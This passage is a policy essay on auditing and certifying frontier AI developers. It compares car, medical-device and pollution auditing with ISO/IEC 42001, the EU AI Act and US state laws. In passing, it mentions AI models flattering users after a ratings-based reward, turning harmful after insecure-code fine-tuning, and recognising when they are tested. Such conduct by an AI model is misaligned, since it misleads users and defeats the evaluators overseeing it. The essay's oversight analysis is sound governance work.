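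An AI developer could keep a similar record. It could list the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the filters, the tools and a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, which is a short code that changes if even one digit of the file changes. An auditor could then confirm that the model on sale was the one that was tested. Deciding which changes affect safety would be harder. A carmaker can ask whether an update affects compliance with the steering rules because those rules already exist and cover a defined part of the car.

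### Driverless cars

Self-driving software is closer to a frontier model, because nobody can list every situation it will meet. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE, the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers need safety management systems that cover the whole life of the driving software, and UN News (2026) says these systems must be audited.

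If premise 3 held anywhere in the car industry, it would probably be here. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told UNECE's vehicle forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

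The manufacturer still has to make a safety case for its driving system, however good its management is. If it uses simulated roads as evidence, it also has to show that the simulation is credible. The negotiators now rely less on fixed tests of the product, but they still require evidence about the product itself.

The regulation is too new for anyone to know whether it works, and negotiators are already discussing changes. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to harmonise the audits and for countries to recognise each other's certificates. An emergency plan would make at least as much sense for an AI model, since a fault in the weights reaches every user at once.

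### The FDA's attempt to certify the developer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has come closest to testing premise 3. In July 2017 it announced the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, for companies whose software has a medical purpose, such as detecting an irregular heartbeat. The FDA's usual reviews suited hardware that stayed the same for years, but a software company might want to release an improvement every few weeks.

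The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a proactive culture. A company that did well could sell some lower-risk software without prior review, and would get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, the company would collect data on how its software performed with real patients. More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

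Starting in 2019, the FDA tested its appraisals on companies that volunteered and compared the shorter review with the ordinary one. Somryst, Pear's app for treating insomnia, went through both reviews at the same time, and the agency cleared it in March 2020 under the ordinary rules. No company in the pilot gained the right to skip a review.

In October 2018, three US senators questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority for such a programme. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency concluded that its model was not practical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. It could test the model only through an existing route for new types of low- and moderate-risk device, which left it with few products to study. It also had no power to restrict a device category created through that route to companies it had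 appraised.

Pre-Cert therefore ended mainly for legal reasons, and its supporters can fairly say that nobody showed the idea to be wrong. But in five years, with willing companies, the FDA didn't find out whether companies with better appraisals made safer software. To find out, it would have had to appraise many companies, let their products onto the market and wait to see which products harmed patients. A regulator of frontier AI would have fewer companies to study and might be much less willing to wait.

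Companies can also change quickly. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the final report. An appraisal of its culture from the previous year would have been little help to a regulator trying to find out who was still there to fix a fault in the software.

### Changes approved in advance

In December 2022, three months after the Pre-Cert report, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*. A company submits such a plan with its device. If the FDA approves both, the company can later make the changes in the plan without seeking approval again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

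According to that guidance, a plan has to contain:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which includes the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests each new version must pass, and how it will release the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might expect hospitals to buy new scanners and want to retrain the program on images from them. The plan might say that each new version must find at least 94 percent of collapsed lungs in a set of 2,000 images that the maker never uses for training, with no more false alarms than the approved version. A version that meets both requirements can go to hospitals. If it fails either one, the maker has to keep the old version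 in use and find out what went wrong. If the maker wants the program to look for tumours too, it needs a new approval, because the plan covered only collapsed lungs.

The regulator reviews the limits before the change is made, while nobody knows the test results, so the company can't move them after a disappointing test. Because that review is already done, the company can release an improvement in days. This seems better than Pre-Cert for both sides, because the FDA only has to judge whether this plan would catch a bad version of this product, not whether the company is excellent in general.

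Change plans would suit some AI work well. A frontier developer that regularly adjusts its model's tone, or retrains it to refuse newly discovered attacks, could agree in advance on the tests and limits for those updates. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, unlike an X-ray program, and a change meant for one can affect others. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. That model would have passed if the plan for coding changes had required only coding tests. The tests in a developer's plan would therefore have to be much broader than the change. A new base model (the result of the first and longest training run) would probably be too different from the old one for any advance plan to cover.

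### Audit findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach to the audit itself, called *live certification*. Each certificate lists the conditions it rests on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how it reaches users, and defines which changes are serious enough to require a new assessment. The developer keeps these records current and warns the auditor of planned changes. After a serious change, the certificate is flagged or drops to a lower status until the auditor has reviewed the change.

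Auditors might do deep assessments once or twice a year. Releases and incidents would prompt reviews in between, and training runs could too. Automated monitoring would send an alert when something moved outside the certified limits.

The speed of releases is a good argument for this. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that the model, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks, or about one every twelve days. At that rate, an auditor who visits once a year would find about thirty new models since the last visit. An automotive certification body has up to 120 days to close a major nonconformity, and Google would release about ten models in that time.

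Auditors would have to write the conditions carefully. If every finding depended on the exact model version, then by the same figures a certificate for Google would have been valid for less than two weeks at a time that autumn, and customers would soon learn to ignore the flag. A finding that the safety team can block a release should depend on facts about the team, such as who leads it and whom that person reports to, and should remain valid when the model changes. But a finding that the model won't help someone attack a power grid should lapse when the weights change.

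Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in their proposal, which is that nobody yet agrees on what should trigger a new certification. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters to people who read the accounts, but no equivalent exists for a change in what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues also point out that changes in a model's behaviour can be subtle or gradual, and warn auditors against overreacting to every change.

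Automated monitoring can send alerts only about things that somebody decided to measure. A monitor at OpenAI in April 2025 would have immediately detected that GPT-4o had new weights, but it would have needed a test for flattery to detect the flattery, and the release process had none.

### Possible triggers for an AI developer

The table below illustrates how change triggers might work for an AI developer. No regulator has adopted it, and no standard includes it. "Approval" means that someone outside the team that made the change, either a regulator or an independent tester with the power to refuse, must accept the evidence first.

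| Change | What earlier evidence may no longer show | Illustrative trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | What the model can do and how it tends to behave | Full evaluation and approval before anyone uses it beyond the team that trains and tests it |
| Further reinforcement learning or fine-tuning | How it tends to behave, even on unrelated tasks | A broad, fixed set of tests for every version meant for use; approval if a result crosses a limit set in advance, or if the developer rewards something new |
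| New system prompt | Its tone, what it refuses, and whose instructions it follows | A log entry and an automated retest; approval if the change removes a safeguard that an earlier approval relied on |
| New tools | What it can do outside the conversation | Approval if it can newly spend money, contact people, or run programs with internet access |
| Wider internal use | Who can misuse it, and what it could damage before release | Notice before use spreads across the company; approval before it gets control over training, security or the tests of its successors |
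| New test or monitoring method | Whether new results are comparable with old ones | Both methods run on the same model before the developer drops the old one |

A new base model needs new approval before internal use because a developer may use a model inside the company for months before selling it. New tools need approval even if the weights haven't changed, because a model that drafts emails is a different product once it can send them. The last row, which is based on Prestolite's rule about inspection methods, covers changes to tests, because a developer can report progress it hasn't made by replacing a difficult test with an easier one.

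The row on reinforcement learning is the hardest to get right. Developers make many such adjustments, and requiring full approval for each would slow down useful corrections as well as bad ideas. Requiring approval only for large adjustments would leave out small ones with wide effects. Running a broad set of tests for every adjustment is a compromise. It uses computing power but little staff time, and people need to look closely only when a result crosses a limit or the developer has started to reward a new kind of behaviour.

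The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have needed approval under this rule, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The approval requirement alone would not have stopped the release. The approver would also have needed to ask what else people give a thumbs-up to, and then either find a test for flattery or listen to the expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

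The rules would also need an exception for emergencies. OpenAI's first response to the flattery was to change the system prompt on a Sunday night. If that change had needed approval, the model would have gone on flattering people until the approval came. A developer should be able to immediately withdraw a model, restore an approved version or tighten a safeguard, and report the change afterwards. Automotive suppliers likewise have to contain a fault before they have finished investigating it.

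Small changes can add up. Suppose a developer needs approval if an update makes a model more than three points worse on a test of honesty. Five updates that each lower the score by two points would leave the model ten points worse without any of them needing approval. The developer should compare each new version with the last approved version, not with the one just before it.

A developer might also describe a large change as several small ones, or classify a new tool as an old one renamed. Like carmakers under Regulation 156, the developer would classify most changes itself, so the yearly auditor should check how well it does this. The auditor could randomly pick 20 changes that the developer had logged as minor and reassess each one. If a tenth of the changes logged as minor were misclassified, the sample would have a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, chance of including at least one of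 them. If only one in a hundred were misclassified, the chance would fall to 18 percent, and the auditor would need a sample of about 200 to raise it to 87 percent.

Rapid change helps the auditor in one respect. Five major releases a year are too few to establish whether a company's release process works, but a developer that logs several hundred smaller changes gives the auditor plenty of decisions to check. The sample is only useful if the log is complete, so the auditor would also have to compare the log with the developer's computer records of what it trained and released.

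## The standard an AI developer would be audited against

An auditor who samples a developer's change log needs a written rule to compare it with. Premise 4 is that a written standard exists and is specific enough for two competent auditors to find roughly the same faults. AI now has an international management-system standard, a European one, and several laws that call for written safety frameworks. But much of the text in these standards and laws leaves the developer to decide what level of safety is enough.

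### Making a requirement auditable

An auditor can use a requirement if it states a definite duty, carrying out that duty leaves evidence, and two auditors who saw the evidence would reach the same finding. The calibration rule at the caliper plant easily meets all three conditions. Each measuring tool must have a current calibration, shown by a sticker and an entry on a list. Three torque wrenches had neither, so two auditors would reach the same finding.

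The rule "developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities before release" doesn't specify which capabilities matter, how hard the testers must try, or what happens if the result is bad. One auditor might accept a two-page memo saying that staff asked the model some questions about weapons and saw nothing alarming, while another might expect months of trials with biologists. The rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

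For biological weapons, an auditable version might look like this:

| Duty | Evidence | What both auditors would record as a nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Run every test on the developer's published list on the exact weights, before anyone outside the training and testing team uses them | Test logs with dates and a hash of the weights | The hash doesn't match the model in use, or the tests finished too late |
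| Attempt each task at least 30 times with the filters off | Complete transcripts, including failed attempts | Missing transcripts, or filters left on |
| Set the score that will hold the model back before the first attempt | A dated file that nobody can alter afterwards | No score, or a date later than the first result |
| If a result crosses that score, hold the model back until a named officer accepts stronger safeguards in writing | The release record and the signed decision | The model went into use without the signature |

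(Thirty attempts give a 96 percent chance of seeing, at least once, something the model does one time in ten.)

Suppose a developer finishes these tests on 4 June, runs one more round of fine-tuning on 6 June, and releases the result on 10 June. The hash of the released weights won't match the hash of the tested weights, so both auditors would record a nonconformity without knowing any biology or whether the model is dangerous. They might still disagree about the grade, so the standard should classify any release of untested weights as a major nonconformity.

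The owner of a scheme could test its wording by sending two teams separately to audit the same developer. Say one team records 12 faults and the other records 10, with six in common. If all faults are equally easy to find, the total is about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so the teams have found 16 and missed about four. The true total would be higher if some faults are hard for everyone to spot. If the teams missed faults, the scheme needs longer audits or better auditors. If both teams saw the same record and only one considered it a fault, the requirement needs rewriting.

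Under the rewritten rule, the developer chooses the tests and the score, so it could list three easy tests and pass every audit. Adding the words "the tests must be suitable" would again allow two auditors to disagree.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued in 2023. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products, so a bank that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the model behind it could both be certified.

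ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's other management-system standards, so a factory manager would recognise it. The organisation decides what its system covers, writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. After a nonconformity, it has to look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and review whether the correction worked. The automotive scheme requires the same steps, but with deadlines of 15 and 60 days that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have.

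An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, including one on testing. The testing control requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures" for its AI system and to specify criteria for using them. An auditor can check that a developer has tests and criteria, but the control doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. An organisation can also leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a *statement of applicability*. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

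A determined auditor could still use the standard to check a good deal. Risk assessments must be designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so the auditor could ask two of the developer's teams to assess the same model separately and compare their answers. The organisation must also repeat its assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur. The word "significant" is too vague to audit on its own, but a developer that adopts a list of change triggers has defined it. The standard also gives concrete guidance on raising concerns. It recommends anonymous reporting, protection from reprisals, and qualified staff with the power to investigate, although an organisation can ignore this guidance without having to justify its decision.

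ISO/IEC 42001 therefore resembles ISO 9001 more than it resembles IATF 16949. Frontier developers have a general layer of rules, but nothing like the industry-wide and carmaker-specific requirements that car suppliers must also meet.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, serves part of the purpose that the IATF Rules serve for cars. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 for the certification bodies that audit AI management systems. It covers what auditors must know, how to calculate audit length, when to make a special visit, and how to suspend a certificate or reduce its scope. ISO adds that certifiers can build it into wider schemes for AI products. According to its introduction, such a scheme can use the management-system certificate to avoid testing twice. ISO evidently treats system and product certificates as separate documents, as carmakers do.

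### Which developers hold a certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January of that year, six months before ISO published the rules for auditors. Schellman, a certification body that an American accreditation board had vetted, issued the certificate. Anthropic called it independent validation of a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI systems. Anthropic's help centre lists the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends users of the consumer versions to another page.

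OpenAI's scope is the broadest. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its system covers consumer and business products and the models themselves, with OpenAI acting as both producer and provider. A customer would have trouble matching that statement to a particular product, because the table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has columns for several security and privacy standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

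Google's certificate covers products, namely Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The list doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. Google also states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

Other large companies have certified particular services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, named four services and reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Microsoft certified its Copilot assistants for office software and also holds a certificate for the models it offers through its Azure cloud. IBM's certificate names a family of models, Granite, which is closer to what a safety regulator would want to see.

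Scope matters because a developer's riskiest model may be one it hasn't released. The automotive Rules require a plant's audit to include its design office, even if that office is far away. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set the scope itself, after considering its circumstances and what interested parties require. A certificate for a chat product may therefore provide little assurance about a model that staff have been using internally for three months.

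Even a certificate with the widest scope wouldn't show that a model had passed any particular test. Eighteen months after Anthropic announced its certificate, Mythos 5 affected real people during AISI's hacking exercise. Schellman may still have done a good audit, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a model may do such things. An auditor could find every document in order without judging how often the model does them. AWS's clean surveillance audit is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could reflect excellent management, or requirements that a competent company can easily meet.

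### Two sets of European rules

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed legal rules on how AI companies manage quality, but most of those rules aren't about frontier models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
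|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that ranks job applicants | A frontier developer's main model |
| Duty | Run a quality management system (Article 17) | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) |
| Detailed text | EN 18286:2026 | Safety and security chapter of the code of practice |
| Who checks | Often the provider itself; sometimes a notified body | The European Commission |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2025 |

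A frontier model can be part of a high-risk system. If a software company uses a frontier model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, Article 17 applies to that company as the tool's provider.

Article 17 requires that company to have written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, record-keeping, incident reports and changes to the system, and to make particular people accountable for them. Annex VII describes an outside assessment in which a notified body audits the quality management system and separately examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system. The notified body can demand more tests or run its own and, if it has no other way to determine whether the system complies, get access to the trained model. Afterwards it carries out periodic audits, and the provider needs its approval for changes that could affect compliance.

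Annex VII is close to what carmakers do, since it requires checks of both the organisation and the product and has a rule for changes. But it applies to very few systems. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, it can be mandatory only for biometric ones, such as face recognition, and their providers can often avoid it by fully applying the official standards. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software assess themselves.

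National standards bodies commented and voted on prEN 18286, the draft standard for Article 17, in late 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards organisations, announced the finished version, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026. The Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Anda Bologa, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, explains that a company that follows a listed standard can get a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. An ISO certificate is a commercial credential and doesn't have that effect. The standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, according to StandICT.eu's *EN 18286:2026* (2026).

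The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2027, as National Law Review reports. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish its work.

For frontier models, the relevant text is a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter write a framework describing how they will assess systemic risks and when they will consider those risks acceptable. They must define risk levels in terms of what a model can do, but each developer decides where the levels lie.

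Some of the code is nearly specific enough to audit. Its eighth commitment requires a developer to say who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explains this commitment and gives practical recommendations, including a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. It appeared more than a year after the code. The allocation of responsibilities is among the easiest things to audit, so a rule about whether a model is safe enough will presumably need much more explanation.

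### State laws in America

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law doesn't require an outside audit, although the framework has to explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

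New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws turn a company's promises into legal duties, which gives the company a reason to word them cautiously. A developer can break a promise that says "we will pause," but probably not one that says "we will consider pausing."

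### Following a framework and having a good one

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint for a federal law, distinguishes *compliance* from *adequacy*, which most talk of "auditing safety" blurs together. Compliance means that a developer follows its published framework, and adequacy means that the framework meets minimum standards set by the government. ARI thinks approved private auditors could eventually check compliance, because they would be comparing a developer's conduct with a fixed text. It would leave adequacy to the government permanently, because deciding how much risk the public should bear is a matter of policy.

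If certificates depended only on whether developers kept their own commitments, developers would learn to promise less. For example, one developer might promise ten expert trials for every new model and run nine, while another promises to "take account of expert views" and reads an email from a biologist. An auditor who checked only compliance would record a nonconformity against the first developer but not the second.

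ARI objects that the state laws require frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. It also accuses all three leading developers of retreating from safety promises, or finding ways round them, since about 2024. ARI is campaigning for federal rules and makes the accusation without describing the cases, so the claim needs more support. Developers can, however, revise their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

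Revising a framework is often sensible. For example, a developer should drop a test that its models have learned to recognise. But if a developer weakens its framework in May, after an audit in March, and releases a model under the new version in June, the auditor will find the following March that every release complied with the rules in force at the time.

A scheme could deal with the worst of this by having the auditor judge each model against the version of the framework that applied when its tests began. A developer could still weaken its framework, but only for models whose tests hadn't started, so it couldn't lower the standard for a model after seeing a disappointing result.

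Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors compare a company's practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, so that an audit doesn't just confirm that the company meets the ones it prefers. The audit would then partly assess whether the company's practices are adequate. But best practice is an unreliable standard in an industry with so few companies. If none of them tests for something, an auditor can't call the omission unusual. ARI tries to avoid this problem by letting the regulator use current practice as evidence of what is feasible without treating it as a limit.

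### Who wrote the car industry's standard

An automotive auditor rarely has to think about adequacy, because somebody else has already dealt with it. The carmaker's drawing gives the permitted dimensions of the caliper, and the carmaker, as a buyer, helped to write the standard for the plant. Carmakers pay when parts arrive late and often when cars have to come back, so they have a reason to ask for a lot, and a supplier that finds the requirements tiresome can't revise them in May. (Buyers can be fooled too, as Takata's customers were.)

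A frontier developer writes its own equivalent of a part's drawing, its inspection plan and the rule for when it is good enough to ship. A large customer such as a bank might well insist on a model that gets account balances right, but it has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon, or what the developer does with versions that the developer never sells. The people who would suffer from those failures aren't party to any contract, so a government has to play the role that the buyer plays in the car industry.

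European standards have moved some way in this direction. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* notes that the 2025 draft defined quality as obeying the law and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and no longer as satisfying customers. It also notes that a company could build the requirements into an existing automotive quality system.

Having official standards bodies write the standard leaves open who influences the text. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission in November 2026 on how those bodies work. Outsiders need to be able to see whether companies are drafting the standard they will be audited against.

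### Whether to write the standard now

There is a reasonable case for waiting. There is no agreed way to measure many of the properties that matter, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and methods that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's. Standards also change slowly. The second edition of IATF 16949 is due almost eleven years after the first. A committee that chose its tests today could oblige developers to spend years running tests known to be useless, while certificates based on those tests reassured customers. Europe set a date for its rules on high-risk AI before the standards existed, then had to postpone it by sixteen months.

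ARI proposes minimum standards that rise over time. The regulator would review them on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and the findings of earlier examinations. It could raise them when one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but only if this didn't reduce the public's margin of safety.

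This would stop developers from quietly retreating and let the regulator learn from each cycle, which it can't do while it waits. The last condition is harder to apply than ARI suggests.

The regulator would have to compare safety margins under an old test and a new one, and the main argument for waiting is that there is no good way to measure those margins. Running both tests on the same model would help only if at least one of them was a good test. Developers' incentives are also mixed. A leading developer might gladly demonstrate a measure that its rivals would then have to pay for, while a struggling one might keep a useful safeguard secret so that it never became compulsory.

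The case for waiting is strongest for particular tests and pass marks, and weak for nearly everything else in the auditable rule on biological weapons. Existing science is enough to require a developer to test the weights it releases, set its limits before it sees the results, keep the transcripts, and name the person who can stop a release. Premise 4 could hold for those requirements within a year or so, if someone with authority wrote them down. It doesn't yet hold for whether a model is safe enough, because two competent auditors could still disagree about that in good faith.

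A standard could put the lasting duties in its main text and the tests in an annex that lapsed every twelve months unless the regulator renewed it. The car industry already has a similar split, since carmakers revise their own requirements far more often than the IATF revises its standard. Annual expiry would remove obsolete tests without anyone having to prove them obsolete, but the regulator would need people who could write better ones every year.

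## Who the auditors are, who pays them and what they can see

A clear standard doesn't help much if the auditor would rather not find problems. Premise 5 is that auditors are able, independent and well informed. The automotive scheme starts with an obvious handicap, because each parts plant chooses and pays its own certification body. A plant that dislikes one certifier's findings has 40 others to choose from.

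### How the IATF supervises auditors

The IATF supervises certification bodies through five oversight offices, in the United States, Italy, France, Britain and Germany. Their work includes *witness audits*, in which an observer follows an auditor around a plant and assesses the auditor's work. One certification body, TÜV NORD, requires its clients to accept witness audits by the IATF and by TÜV NORD itself, and to give the IATF their final audit reports and nonconformity records on request. A client that refuses is in breach of contract and can lose its certificate.

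Auditors need several years of practical experience in car manufacturing or a closely related field, and must pass the IATF's own examinations. They also need to hear from the plant's own staff. Many plants hire consultants to set up their quality systems, and a good consultant can answer an auditor's questions better than the staff can. TÜV NORD therefore bars a client's quality consultants from the site during an audit and ends the audit if they take part, even indirectly. The plant must also declare any such consultancy it has bought since the last visit.

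A plant can move to another certification body, but not to escape a bad result. Before the new certifier's first audit, the plant must deal with its open nonconformities and its customers' formal complaints. It has to hand over three years of audit reports, and the new team can't include anyone who has audited the site before. The plant must also have had at least two surveillance audits since it last changed certifier. With yearly audits, a plant that switches in 2026 can't switch again until about 2029.

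These rules do less to stop a plant from picking a lenient certifier at the start and staying with it. In that case the scheme relies on witness audits and on the carmakers, who count the bad parts they receive and can complain about a certified supplier. A certifier whose clients keep drawing complaints will have to explain why.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. It required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules:

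- the experiment assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- the auditor's fee came from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to pay for a proper audit;
- engineers from independent technical colleges measured the pollution again at a random sample of the plants;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. When the researchers had the same group of plants measured independently, 59 percent exceeded it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

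The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants making most of the reductions. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

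The experiment changed several things together, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. For example, assigning auditors at random might achieve little if nobody repeated their measurements. But the experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison of firms that chose different auditors for their own reasons.

The people who breathe a Gujarat factory's smoke aren't its customers, so no buyer makes up for the auditor's conflict of interest the way a carmaker does. An AI developer's auditor would be in much the same position.

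A second team could also recheck parts of an AI audit. It could take the same model weights, confirm their hash, rerun a random tenth of the developer's tests and check whether a transcript that the first auditor called complete really was. It could not check the judgement that a framework is good enough in the same way, because it would only be offering another opinion.

### What factory auditors report

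Companies that sell clothes, toys and electronics often pay for audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories, or make the suppliers pay. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one auditing company carried out in 66 countries. They used regression models to find which factors were associated with the number of reported violations.

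Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

Nobody went back to these factories to count the violations the auditors had missed, so a shorter list of violations could reflect a better factory rather than a less thorough audit. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the finding about repeat visits agrees with the FDA research on inspectors who kept returning to the same medical device plants.

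The most promising recent idea for AI is to place evaluators inside a developer for months at a time. They will learn things that a visitor would miss, but they will also get to know the people they are assessing, which may make them less impartial. A scheme could reduce that risk while keeping the access by replacing some of the team every year.

### Four levels of assurance

An honest auditor can still be wrong if the company controls what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much they took on trust in each audit, using four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs).

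| Level | What the auditor has to go on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access; relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes; the best practice as of January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
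| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something important | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

Non-public information here includes a model's internal workings, its training methods, the developer's use of computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. An auditor doesn't need all of it for every question. To check whether the developer tested the released weights, the auditor needs the weight files and the test logs. To find out whether the developer has another, riskier model that it hasn't disclosed, the auditor might have to account for most of the developer's chips.

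The deceptions at Takata and PIP show why the last row matters. Reaching AAL-4 will require new technical methods as well as more generous contracts, and Brundage and colleagues want pilots to begin before anyone needs the results. In the meantime, a certificate for an AI developer should state its level, because a customer who sees only "certified" might reasonably assume that someone had ruled out fraud.

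### METR at Anthropic

Since January, at least one developer has given outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information from its reports, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto publication.

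METR relies on donations rather than fees from Anthropic, although AI companies give it access to models and free *tokens*, the units of text they charge for when someone uses a model. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR staff had been working inside Anthropic since August on a narrower question: how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times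 as fast.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, but readers still have to trust METR.

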